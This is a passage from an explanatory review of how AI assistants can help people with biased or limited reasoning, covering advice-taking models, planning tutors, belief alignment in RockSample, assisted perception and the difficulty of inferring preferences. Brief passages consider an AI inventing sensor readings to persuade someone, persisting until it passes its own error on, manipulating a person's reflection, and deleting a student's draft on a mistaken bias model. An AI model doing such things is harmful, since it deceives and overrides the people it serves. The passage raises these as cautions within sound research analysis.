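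*Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020) distinguishes advice that is best for those who follow it from advice that does less for each follower but that more people will follow. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives a way to compute the best recommendation when people will follow it only part of the time. The method guarantees an improvement on what people would have done anyway. An AI can also stay silent. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a system that learns which advice a person tends to accept and concentrates on getting those cases right. This selectiveness helps when people judge advice poorly; if they judged it perfectly and considering it took no effort, the system could advise on everything.

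### Inferring the limits from behaviour

Elmalech and colleagues' adviser used the same standard of intuitiveness for every person. An AI that inferred each person's limits could give the best advice to those who would take it and offer compromises only to the rest.

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) designed an assistant that starts out knowing neither the person's goal nor her biases. It is meant for someone like an architect, who can recognise a good design for a new client but can't write down exactly what makes it good. The assistant suggests actions and learns from whether the person accepts them.

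To learn from her reactions, it needs a model of how she reacts. In theirs, she first picks the best action she can think of, with some randomness. Then she compares it with the suggestion and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(suggestion) − Q(own choice))))

Q is the value she puts on an action, given her possibly mistaken view of the problem, and β measures how sensitive her choices are to differences in value. With β = 1, she switches 73 per cent of the time if the suggestion looks one point better to her and 27 per cent of the time if it looks one point worse. The assistant works out which combinations of goal and bias make her actual behaviour likely, much as the centaur's AI did with overrides.

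De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant with simulated people on planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock. It did better than systems that first learned the person's goal and then made all the decisions themselves, and it also did better when it took account of the person's biases. An assistant that only advises can be bolder, since it can count on the person to reject a bad idea. A version that could also act by itself scored higher still, but gave up some of that protection.

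A single rejection is hard to interpret because it can have several explanations. Someone who turns down a museum might dislike museums or overestimate how long it takes to get there. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour alone does not always reveal which explanation is right.

Inference is easier when the AI already knows the goal and has to find only one limit. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) did this for forgetfulness in *More Than Irrational*. Their simulated person has to look at an object in one room, remember it and walk to whichever end of a corridor has the matching object. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing.

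Different rates of forgetting lead to different behaviour, even though each simulated person does the best she can:

- With a perfect memory, she looks once and walks straight to the goal.
- With a 40 per cent chance of forgetting, she looks several times before leaving.
- With a 70 per cent chance, she sets off, forgets and goes back to check.
- If she forgets everything at once, she doesn't bother to look and guesses.

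Looking would only waste the last person's time, though an observer might call her careless for not doing it. The AI considered 11 possible rates and worked out the right one from her movements. At first it could not always tell 40 per cent from 60 per cent, because both rates lead to similar behaviour. After 45 steps, its average error had fallen by 90 per cent.

The AI could then do nothing, remind the person of what she had seen for a small penalty, or tell her where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories mostly alone and to give moderately forgetful people more hints, including reminders shortly before they had to choose which way to go. It mainly gave directions to people who forgot almost at once, since they would have forgotten a reminder just as quickly.

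This is a good example of why the type of limit matters, but the test was easy because the AI knew how memory worked in the simulation and the true rate was always on its list. Zhu and colleagues accept that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

Some evidence on real people comes from assistants that track attention. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) compared a text-only assistant with one that also tracked where users looked. The second assistant used hesitation, rereading and long looks at one place as clues to what people found difficult. It improved their recall significantly, they rated it as more accurate and more personal, and they needed fewer words to get help. The main gain may be that people no longer had to explain what they didn't understand, which is hard to do.

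In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested how an assistant can use information about what a person already knows. Their 114 participants monitored four drones, shown as a grid of 24 changing numbers, and clicked on any number that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing told them about some of the upcoming problems. In half the conditions, a voice assistant announced every problem in full, in the order they arose. In the other half, it took account of the briefing. If a participant already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant said only "battery low" and used the time it saved to warn about something else.

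Participants detected more of the problems, and detected them sooner, with the adaptive assistant than with the standard one. They did not report more mental effort, although they had to fill in the gaps themselves. The gain was largest for people who had been told the least, perhaps because the assistant spent more of its time on problems that were new to them. The theory behind the assistant had predicted the opposite, since people who had been told more could fill in more. The experimenters used the briefing to control what participants knew, so the study supports using a good model of the user but doesn't show that an AI could build one by watching the user.

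### Teaching a better way to plan

An AI that can detect where someone's reasoning goes wrong could also tell her. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a tutor that does this. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting rewards and losses. All the amounts were hidden at first, and clicking to reveal one cost a dollar of the game's money. Rewards and losses were at most 4 on the first step but could reach 48 on the last. The clicks made people's planning visible by showing what each person wanted to know and in what order.

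The best strategy is to look at the possible endpoints first. Anyone who finds a 48 should head straight for it without checking what lies on the way. The researchers computed this strategy by treating planning as a decision problem in which each click has a cost but can improve later decisions. If someone made a poor click, the tutor made her wait and highlighted the click she should have made. The wait depended on how much worse her click was than the best one.

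Other participants practised without feedback, or with feedback only on the moves they made. Everyone then took a test without help. The table gives their average scores, where 0 is what random moves would earn and 100 is roughly the best possible result.

| What the test involved | Tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A flight-planning task with five steps and costlier information | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
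| The flight-planning task, a day after training | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A task in which late rewards are no larger than early ones (with a matching tutor) | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip by looking up hotel prices | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The first experiment had about 150 participants, judging by the degrees of freedom in its tests. The tutor raised scores by changing how people planned. Its pupils began planning at an endpoint in 98 per cent of test rounds, against 66 per cent for people who got no feedback. Feedback on moves did little, presumably because telling people which way to go doesn't show them how to work it out.

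The result a day later is especially useful because the tutor was no longer there. The road trip is a harder test because it rewards the same strategy as the spider's web but looks nothing like it. People taught by the tutor did better on it than people who had practised without feedback, but the effect was small (0.18 standard deviations), and their lead over people who had received feedback on their moves could have been due to chance. The researchers expect even less transfer in everyday life, because doing both tasks in one sitting makes it easier to see the connection.

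In a further experiment, the waiting time and the highlighted click improved scores only when combined. In another, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues think such tutors should not go into real use until they can also teach people when a strategy applies.

The tutor also depends on seeing how people plan. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes software that identifies a person's strategy from her clicks in the same three-step task. Six types of strategy covered 96.5 per cent of what people did, so there may be few enough common mistakes for a tutor to recognise. Identifying a strategy is much harder when people plan in their heads, for example when choosing a mortgage, because they leave no such record of clicks.

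### After the help stops

Of the three kinds of help, teaching has the best evidence of leaving people better off once the AI is gone. Callaway and colleagues measured this benefit, though only over a day and on similar tasks.

Steering doesn't change the simulated people. Without the car, the passenger drives past the doughnut shop and stops again, because her discount rate is the same. Real people may learn something from being steered. When Elmalech and colleagues' suboptimal adviser recommended an offer somewhat below 100, between 16 and 30 per cent of participants offered 100, the best answer. The researchers suspect that the advice pointed them in the right direction, but they did not test anyone after taking the adviser away.

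When an AI does the hard part of a task for someone, she may get less practice, a problem that researchers have also studied in doctors. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning* followed a few trainee mathematics teachers who used AI to plan lessons. One of them accepted a complete plan although she was "not very sure that it was a good design". Her job had changed from designing a lesson to approving one. She later noticed a gap in the plan and did some of the reasoning she had skipped. Another trainee did more of the thinking himself by writing his own outline first, but he later added an AI-generated activity without giving a clear reason. The study can describe how this happens, but it has too few cases to show how often.

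Teaching isn't the right choice for every limit. A lesson in planning won't repair a failing memory, and a forgetful person is better off with reminders even if she is just as forgetful when they stop. Teaching also takes time, which may not be worth spending on a decision someone makes only once.

Some designers are trying to build a little teaching into ordinary AI assistants. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes short notes that tell people how they have been using a language-model assistant. The notes encourage people to try a problem themselves and then ask the assistant to check their work, without telling them that using it less would be better. According to the paper, this feedback reduces how much thinking people hand over. *HelpCoach* (2026) coaches people to ask an AI for the specific help they need. Users gave it a higher average rating than a standard assistant (6.2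 against 5.4) for helping them recognise what knowledge they could ask about. These ratings are self-reported, though, and people can feel they have learned to ask better questions without getting better at solving problems on their own.

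## When the person and the AI disagree about the facts

In the simulations with the doughnut shop and the shelter, the person and the AI always agreed on where they were and what was around them. People often have to infer the state of the world from unreliable evidence, as the passenger did with the radio report. Two decision-makers with the same goals and the same evidence can then hold different beliefs, and the person may block a correct action. To help her, the AI must first bring her belief close enough to its own for her to accept its proposal. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem.

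A person and an AI can disagree about the facts because they disagree about how reliable the evidence is, or because they keep track of the evidence differently. For example, someone who forgets old reports will gradually come to disagree with an AI that remembers them all, even if both trust the source equally.

### A rover that measures from a distance

A planning task called RockSample illustrates the problem. A rover has to collect good rocks, avoid bad ones and leave. The rocks' locations are known, but which ones are good is not. The rover can measure a rock from anywhere, but the readings get noisier with distance and are perfect only on top of the rock. The AI correctly believes that the sensor works well from afar, so it plans to measure every rock from the starting corner and drive only to the good ones. The person thinks distant readings are nearly worthless and wants to visit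 every rock.

Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad. The AI assumes distant readings are right 95 per cent of the time, while the person assumes 60 per cent. Each "good" reading multiplies the AI's odds that the rock is good by 19, but the person's by only 1.5.

| "Good" readings in a row | AI's probability that the rock is good | Person's probability | Distance between their beliefs |
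|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 6 | almost 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The person needs six matching readings, whether "good" or "bad", to be more than 90 per cent sure about a rock. The "bad" readings matter more here because the AI saves time by skipping bad rocks. Suppose she lets the rover skip a rock only when she is 90 per cent sure it is bad. A reading takes one minute and the round trip to the rock takes four. After one "bad" reading, the AI is ready to move on. Convincing her would take at least five more minutes, so it is quicker to give in and visit the rock. If the trip took 20 minutes, persuading her would be worth the time.

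Even a good sensor is sometimes wrong, and a wrong reading cancels a right one. With a sensor that is right 95 per cent of the time, she would need 6.7 readings on average. Each reading is also a proposal that she can override, and it looks to her like a wasted minute.

The AI could compromise by measuring from closer up, like the detour around the doughnut shop. If she thought the sensor was 80 per cent accurate from halfway, two agreeing readings there would raise her confidence to 0.94. But if she trusts only a reading taken on top of the rock, no such compromise exists. Çelikok and colleagues argued this from the structure of the task and did not simulate RockSample. In all their experiments, both parties could see the full state of the world.

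### How quickly beliefs can converge

The last column of the table gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ b_AI(s) × log(b_AI(s) / b_person(s))

The sum runs over the possible states s, and D is zero when the two beliefs are the same. In the example, the first two readings move the person's and the AI's beliefs further apart, because the AI learns from them much faster. She starts to catch up only from the third reading.

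Theorem 6.4 of Çelikok and colleagues gives an upper limit on the distance to expect after one more action and observation. It assumes that both parties understand the dynamics correctly and that the AI's model of the sensor is the true one. The limit is

(1 − α)D + 3γ√ε − (γD / (√2 × log(1/μ)))²

- α is the mixing rate of the dynamics. It measures how much the possible futures of two different states overlap, taking the pair that overlaps least.
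- γ is the value of observation. It is the smallest share of a difference between two beliefs that still shows up in the readings they predict. It is 0 if the rover never measures anything and 1 if each observation reveals the state. For one rock and a sensor that is right 95 per cent of the time, it is 0.9.
- ε is the error in the person's sensor model, as a KL divergence from the true one. Here it is 0.33.
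- μ is the lowest probability that either of them gives to any state.

The first term comes from *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998), which showed that mixing shrinks the distance by at least the share α. If there were a 30 per cent chance at every step that a coin toss decided the rock's quality afresh, α would be 0.3. Beliefs of 0.95 and 0.60 would then move to about 0.82 and 0.57, and the distance would fall from 0.33 to 0.14. The person and the AI would agree more because both knew less, so this kind of agreement would do little to help the AI make its case.

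In RockSample even this doesn't happen, because driving leaves the rocks as they are. Lemma 6.3 covers deterministic worlds like this one. If no action merges two states into one, an action only relabels the states, in the same way for both parties, so their beliefs stay exactly as far apart as before. If the rover crushed the rock, "good" and "bad" would both become "crushed" and the disagreement would disappear. But merging states does not always bring their beliefs closer, since the person and the AI may disagree about something else.

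No action in RockSample merges states, so the AI can align beliefs there only through observations. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007) introduced the value of observation in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*. They point out that a designer can often add better sensors but may be unable to change how the world behaves. The rover's AI can only take more measurements, which takes time.

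The theorem guarantees little in the worked example. When α is 0, it guarantees that the beliefs will move closer only if the last term is larger than the middle one. If the sensor is right 95 per cent of the time, the person must already believe that it is about 90 per cent accurate. The last term also shrinks as the AI becomes more certain, because μ approaches zero. The person's belief still approaches the AI's. The guarantee is weak partly because of the method of proof. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) shows that arguments about the expected KL divergence at each step cannot establish exponentially fast convergence.

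The inequality is also false for someone who trusts a nearly useless sensor. Suppose the sensor is right 51 per cent of the time and she thinks it is right 90 per cent of the time. If she and the AI both start from even odds, one "good" reading leaves the AI at 0.51 and her at 0.90, a distance of 0.49. A "bad" reading produces the same distance, but the theorem's limit is 0.04. The mistake comes from a lemma by Even-Dar and colleagues, whose proof squares both sides of an inequality even though the smaller side can be negative. In a task like RockSample, where the dynamics don't change beliefs, adding ε to the limit fixes the theorem.

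Even a repaired theorem would not settle whether the AI should persuade her, because it limits the distance between their beliefs but leaves out the effort of reducing it. With beliefs as far apart as 0.95 and 0.60, both might still want to visit the rock, and then the AI has no reason to align their beliefs. When a decision is close, a much smaller gap can lead to an override.

### When the AI trusts the sensor too much

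Suppose the person is right and distant readings are only 60 per cent accurate. After a single "bad" reading, the AI would skip a rock that has a 40 per cent chance of being good. If it persuades her to trust the sensor as much as it does, she will make the same mistake.

Repeated readings are a safer way to persuade her if their errors are independent, because she weighs each one by her own estimate, which is correct. On average, it would take about 30 readings for the "bad" ones to outnumber the "good" ones by six. By then, the contradictory readings should have made a sensible AI doubt the sensor.

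But errors often repeat. If a shadow makes a good rock look bad, six readings from the same corner may be no more informative than one. Someone who counts them as separate evidence becomes 92 per cent sure that the rock is bad, when they should still be only 60 per cent sure. By persisting, the AI passes its error on to a person who had been right to be cautious.

### Explaining the sensor and checking it

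An explanation could make most of the readings unnecessary. If the AI can show the person why she should place 95 per cent trust in the sensor, one reading is enough. Çelikok and colleagues suggest letting the AI present its predictions to her, but they leave this to future work. Explaining also takes time, and it may convince her even if the AI is wrong.

A safer approach is to test the sensor. The rover can measure a rock from afar, then drive there, as the person wants to do anyway, and compare the two readings. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sensor is 95 per cent accurate and a 90 per cent chance that it is 60 per cent accurate. If ten distant readings in a row are right, the chance that it is 95 per cent accurate rises to about 92 per cent. If the sensor is only 60 per cent accurate, about four readings in ten will be wrong, and the AI can correct its own model.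 Unlike persuasion, this test works even if nobody knows in advance who is mistaken.

Testing takes extra readings on the first trip, but it can save time on all the later ones. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) describes a robot that plans for this kind of delayed benefit. It infers from a person's actions how much she trusts it, and may choose an action partly to change her trust so that later actions bring the team more reward. But the robot aims to increase the team's reward, so whether her trust ends up deserved depends on how good its model is.

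### Displays that allow for a biased reading

The AI can also change the evidence the person sees, rather than how she interprets it. The assistant in *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) estimates the state of the world and predicts what the person would believe after seeing each possible display. It then shows her the display that would bring her belief closest to its own, again measured by KL divergence.

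The assistant tries to give the person an accurate picture of the situation, so it needs a model of how she interprets what she sees. After each attempt, it learns what she was trying to do and looks for beliefs that would make her actions sensible. It doesn't need to know her goal while it is helping, because it only informs her and leaves the decision to her.

Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks:

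- They identified handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time. When the assistant chose the rows, accuracy was 74.2 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent when the rows came in random order.
- They drove a car in a video game whose picture kept freezing. The assistant replaced the old picture with a prediction of the current one, and people stayed on the road much better.
- They found their way around a grid by hearing about one nearby object at a time, using a map with some objects missing. The assistant learned to mention only distinctive objects that were on the map, and people reached their goal faster.
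- They kept a lunar lander level using a tilt indicator. The assistant exaggerated the tilt by a different amount for each person, and the lander tilted less.

The navigation task shows why the assistant needs a model of the person. A version that assumed people knew every object kept mentioning objects missing from their maps. People rated its guidance 5.5 out of 7, no better than the 6.0 they gave unassisted guidance. They gave the version with a learned model of the person 6.9.

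The lander task comes closest to correcting a natural bias, because the researchers created the obstacles in the other tasks. Its result is also the least certain. Reddy and colleagues suspected that people underestimate small tilts, but an exaggerated indicator might simply make them react sooner. Everyone in the lander task played without help first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The navigation task had the same weakness, because the learned assistant always came last. In both tasks, performance jumped when the assistance began, which makes practice a less likely explanation. The researchers could check beliefs only in simulated users, whose beliefs became more accurate.

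No later study seems to have tested the method directly with real people. *Can AI Mitigate Human Perceptual Biases?* (Geuy, Rising and colleagues, 2023) reports a related pilot study, but it gave people AI recommendations for reading charts instead of changing the charts. People worked faster with the recommendations.

How acceptable such a display is depends on what it changes. Choosing which true object to mention still gives the person true information. But in RockSample, the assistant would have to show about seven "good" readings to bring the sceptical person's belief to 0.94, and since it took only one, it would have to invent the other six.

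An AI can help a person by leaving out information, without telling her anything false. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied when an AI that shares a person's goals should limit what she sees. In one example, she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells her which is better, and the full manual also gives the exact values. In their model, people make more mistakes when the options look close in value, so she chooses the worse setting more often when the manual shows that the better one is worth only 1. She earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The gain is small, and it depends on people making mistakes in this way.

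Emmons and colleagues also proved that if the person knows the AI's rule for what to hide, she can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though she may be less certain. For example, an AI that hides incompatible software versions gives her useful information if she knows it does so. It is harder to be open about the exaggerated tilt indicator, because a pilot who knows about the exaggeration may correct for it, and the display would then need a new adjustment. Reddy and colleagues assumed that people would not change how they read the display, but expected any adaptation to help more often than it hurt.

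People sometimes manage a machine's beliefs in the same way. In the *HARPS* (2021) experiments, people helped a drone find a target by describing what they could see, and the drone's software treated their reports as readings from an imperfect sensor. One participant knowingly gave a false report to steer the drone away from a town. A truthful report that the target was not in the town would have worked just as well.

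An altered display can help only if the assistant's picture of the world is better than the person's. In the driving task, the assistant's predictions were imperfect but more useful than a frozen image. In simulations with longer delays, the predictions got worse and so did the driving. A driver who sees only the predicted road has no independent way to notice when the prediction is wrong.

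## Telling a person's mistake from a person's preference

In the doughnut-shop simulation, the researchers knew that the passenger preferred the vegan meal because they had programmed her that way. With a real passenger, the car's software would record only that she stopped for a doughnut. The software needs evidence that stopping was a mistake before it plans a detour.

Suppose a café sells doughnuts and salads, and a customer buys a doughnut. At least three explanations fit.

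| Why she buys the doughnut | Help that suits her | What the same help does for the others |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to eat healthily but gives in at the counter | Let her commit to a salad the day before | Keeps someone who likes doughnuts from having one |
| She likes doughnuts and accepts the effect on her health | Sell her the doughnut | Makes it easier to give in to temptation |
| She wants a salad but thinks the café has none | Tell her about the salads | Very little |

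All three explanations predict the same purchase. If the AI starts out considering them equally likely, it will still consider them equally likely after she has bought a hundred doughnuts. A change in the situation can separate them. If she switches as soon as someone mentions the salads, she probably had a false belief. If she orders a salad for tomorrow and tries to change the order at lunchtime, weak self-control looks more likely, though she may only have wanted to sound sensible when she ordered.

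### Why watching for longer does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). Even if an AI already knows what she would do in every situation, it can't work out R, because for any R there is some planner that produces exactly her behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores R and always does what she does.

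Suppose the customer always orders a salad when she orders a day ahead and always buys a doughnut at the counter. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- She values the salad more, but gives too much weight to immediate pleasure.
- She has no biases. She wants a salad when she orders ahead and a doughnut when she is at the counter.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants the reverse of what the first explanation claims, and plans so perversely that she always works against her own wishes.

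An AI that accepted the last explanation would try to help by cancelling her salads. Nothing she does is evidence against that explanation, though nobody would take it seriously. The AI can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

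When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the fixed routine contains almost nothing else, so it is among the simplest. The explanation with a perverse customer is only two minus signs longer than the one with a sensible customer, one in front of her wants and one in front of her planner, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

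They only conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer than the fixed routine. They argue that it must record how strong every bias is, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The result also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one can make any explanation short. But in any reasonable language, the minus signs still add little length.

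In physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, contrasts this with preferences, because an AI that acts on a person's wants will treat her very differently depending on which explanation of her behavior it picks.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. An AI needs such assumptions too, and researchers have tried several ways of supplying them.

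### Assuming a short list of biases

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for only a few kinds of error and left out the perverse planner. Their simulated person walks through a grid of restaurants, which Çelikok and colleagues later adapted. He may be wrong about which restaurants are open, may discount hyperbolically, may or may not foresee his own temptation, and chooses with some randomness. Like De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, the software weights each combination by how well it explains his behaviour.

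In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two outings. On the third he reached the vegetarian café by a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. The software gave a 59 per cent probability that he preferred the café, even though a simple count of his choices favours doughnuts. Without hyperbolic discounting, it inferred that he preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as a random error.

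Evans and colleagues showed the same outings to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought he preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. Besides, agreement with people would only show that the software shares their assumptions. The researchers themselves wanted a better standard for future work.

In another test, participants wrote their own explanations of why a walker passed one doughnut shop and stopped at a second. Some said he hadn't known the nearer shop was open, some that he preferred the second, and some that he had been heading for the café and couldn't resist stopping. The same kinds of explanation fit the customer. The software and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations, so the software can at least reproduce the ambiguity that people see.

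This approach goes wrong if the real bias isn't on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An AI that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

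### How wrong the assumed bias can be

Some errors about a bias do much more harm than others. Suppose a doughnut gives a customer 5 points immediately and a salad gives her S points a day later. She discounts a reward t days away by dividing it by 1 + 2t. Ten days ahead, she prefers the salad if S/23 exceeds 5/21, that is, if S is above about 5.5. At the counter, she buys the doughnut if S/3 is less than 5, that is, if S is below 15. If she plans to have a salad and then buys a doughnut, S must lie between about 5.5 and 15.

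An AI with a different picture of her discounting would draw other conclusions from the same purchase:

- If it assumes that she doesn't discount at all, it concludes that S is below 5 and that she prefers doughnuts, which is the wrong way round. (Her earlier plan then looks like a random error.)
- If it knows that she discounts hyperbolically but underestimates how steeply, dividing by 1 + t, it puts S between 5.5 and 10. The range is too narrow, but the AI still knows that she values the salad more.

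Her weakness can even be informative. A customer who doesn't discount and buys a salad reveals only that S is above 5 and gives no upper limit.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same patterns in simulations. They simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse and so on by changing the standard equation for the value of an action one part at a time. In one task, a driver could merge between two other cars. A far-sighted driver merged however much she cared about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. Watching the far-sighted driver left the AI about as uncertain as before about which of four candidate reward functions was right, while watching the most short-sighted driver left it about as uncertain as if only two candidates remained.

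This advantage requires the AI to know the driver's bias precisely. When the AI treated systematically biased people as a bit random, as most methods do, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. In many cases, the AI did much better if it knew the right type of bias, even without knowing its strength. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody knows what real people truly want, so they could not have checked the AI's estimates.

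In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors about what a person wants. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, those errors grow at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Whether a roughly right model is good enough therefore depends on whether those assumptions hold for that person.

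False beliefs about the options can do as much damage as biases. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because she can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

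### Learning the biases from data

If no list of biases is complete, an AI could try to learn how people plan from their behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried this with 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids. Half of the kinds acted partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the simulated people planned, then used it to infer their goals. The table shows how much reward the AI could get for the simulated people by acting on the goals it inferred.

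| How the neural network represents the person's planning | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| She plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| She plans well but chooses with some randomness | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks in which the AI knows her goal | 89.5% |
| Learned without known goals, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned without known goals or a starting assumption | 2.6% |

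Learning how a person plans worked better than assuming the wrong model of it. But the last row shows the practical effect of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the method learned almost nothing useful without the assumption that people are roughly competent. All the methods also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

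Shah and colleagues were pessimistic because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the simulated person had no bias, the AI earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward with an exact planning method, but only 86 to 89 per cent with the learned ones. They concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this mainly for people who don't act at random. Across all 12 kinds of simulated people, the exact method averaged only 71.9 per cent, because it failed badly with several whose choices were partly random. Better networks might also reduce the loss, but no such improvement can replace the assumption of competence, because the need for it doesn't come from the technology.

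### Testing people and asking them

An AI can also test people rather than only watch them. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when a test can reveal a bias. Their simulated person repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. The AI sees her choices but not the results.

Suppose a café's salads are good on half of all days, but a customer misremembers 40 per cent of the bad ones as good. To her, they seem good on 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of days. She behaves exactly like someone with an accurate memory at a café where 70 per cent of the salads are good. An AI that sees only what she orders cannot tell the two customers apart. In the simulations, every method of classifying people was right half the time, no better than guessing. An AI that also knew how good the salads were could learn to tell them apart.

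Confirmation bias is easier to expose. The surer a person with this bias already is, the more readily she ignores bad results, so she can get stuck with a poor option for good. In the simulations, the AI made one option fail repeatedly, and unbiased people gave it up while biased people kept choosing it. Sixteen failures in a row were enough to separate the two groups almost completely.

Biechy and colleagues consider even this far too disruptive for real users. They would prohibit made-up results and allow such tests only with consent and when little is at stake. Nobody has yet shown which test would reveal a fixed misperception like the customer's. A well-founded belief could also look like a bias in such a test, since someone who has eaten fifty good salads there has reason to discount a few bad ones.

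Some mistakes disappear with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) considered a person who chooses badly at first and gradually improves. They proved that an AI can learn what she wants in some of these cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. A fixed bias gives the AI less information about what she wants, because her later choices are no better than her early ones.

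Alternatively, the AI can ask the person. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) learns from a person's demonstrations, draws her attention to whatever the demonstrations left unclear, and asks for new ones. With the customer, the AI might point out the sugar content and see what she orders next. The method assumes that this changes what she pays attention to but not what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when we ask people, because an answer is also behaviour. Someone who says she wants to eat healthily may mean it or may want to make a good impression. But it is safer to assume that people usually tell the truth about simple things than to assume that they want whatever they buy. Trusting people's answers works best for facts, such as whether she knew about the salads. It is less reliable for values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's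 stated values can change with the order of the questions.

### By whose standard is it a mistake?

Even complete knowledge of the customer would not settle whether Tuesday's doughnut was a mistake. She might enjoy it at noon, regret it at six, and say when she reflects on it on Sunday that one a week would be fine. Any of these three judgments could serve as the standard for deciding.

Treating what a person chooses in the moment as her preference best protects her from an AI that claims to know better. But under this standard, only slips and choices based on misinformation count as mistakes, so giving in to temptation never does.

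Her later regret reflects how things turned out. But by six the pleasure is over and only the downsides are left, so regret is biased against treats. She might also have regretted the salad if she had chosen it. And people regret good decisions that turn out badly through bad luck.

The best of these standards seems to be what she would endorse after reflection, because she can then weigh the pleasure against the drawbacks. It is also the hardest to apply, because usually nobody has observed the reflection and the AI has to predict it. The outcome may also depend on who leads the discussion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An AI that leads the discussion could therefore influence whether she endorses its help.

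*Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests that the right standard depends on why a person's preferences changed. Her earlier preferences seem the right ones to use if she gave in to temptation, and her new ones if she fell ill or became a parent. This is sensible, but the AI then has to know why her preferences changed, which again requires telling a mistake from a preference.

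Researchers often decide by definition which choices count as mistakes. Çelikok and colleagues' doughnut simulation treats exponential discounting as correct, so the person's hyperbolic discounting is wrong from the start. Their story gives better grounds for the car's detour, because the passenger asked the car to help her eat healthily and regrets the doughnut afterwards. An AI can use a request made in advance as evidence of what a person wants without guessing at their true self, although people may also change their minds for good reasons.

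### Nudging, teaching and leaving people alone

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for steering people in *Nudge* (2008). A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers will take more of whatever is there. Since no arrangement is neutral, they argue, the manager may as well choose one that makes customers better off by their own judgment, as long as every option stays available. The same argument applies to an AI that has to propose some route. But the manager has to know what customers would judge to be better, so nudging still requires telling mistakes from preferences.

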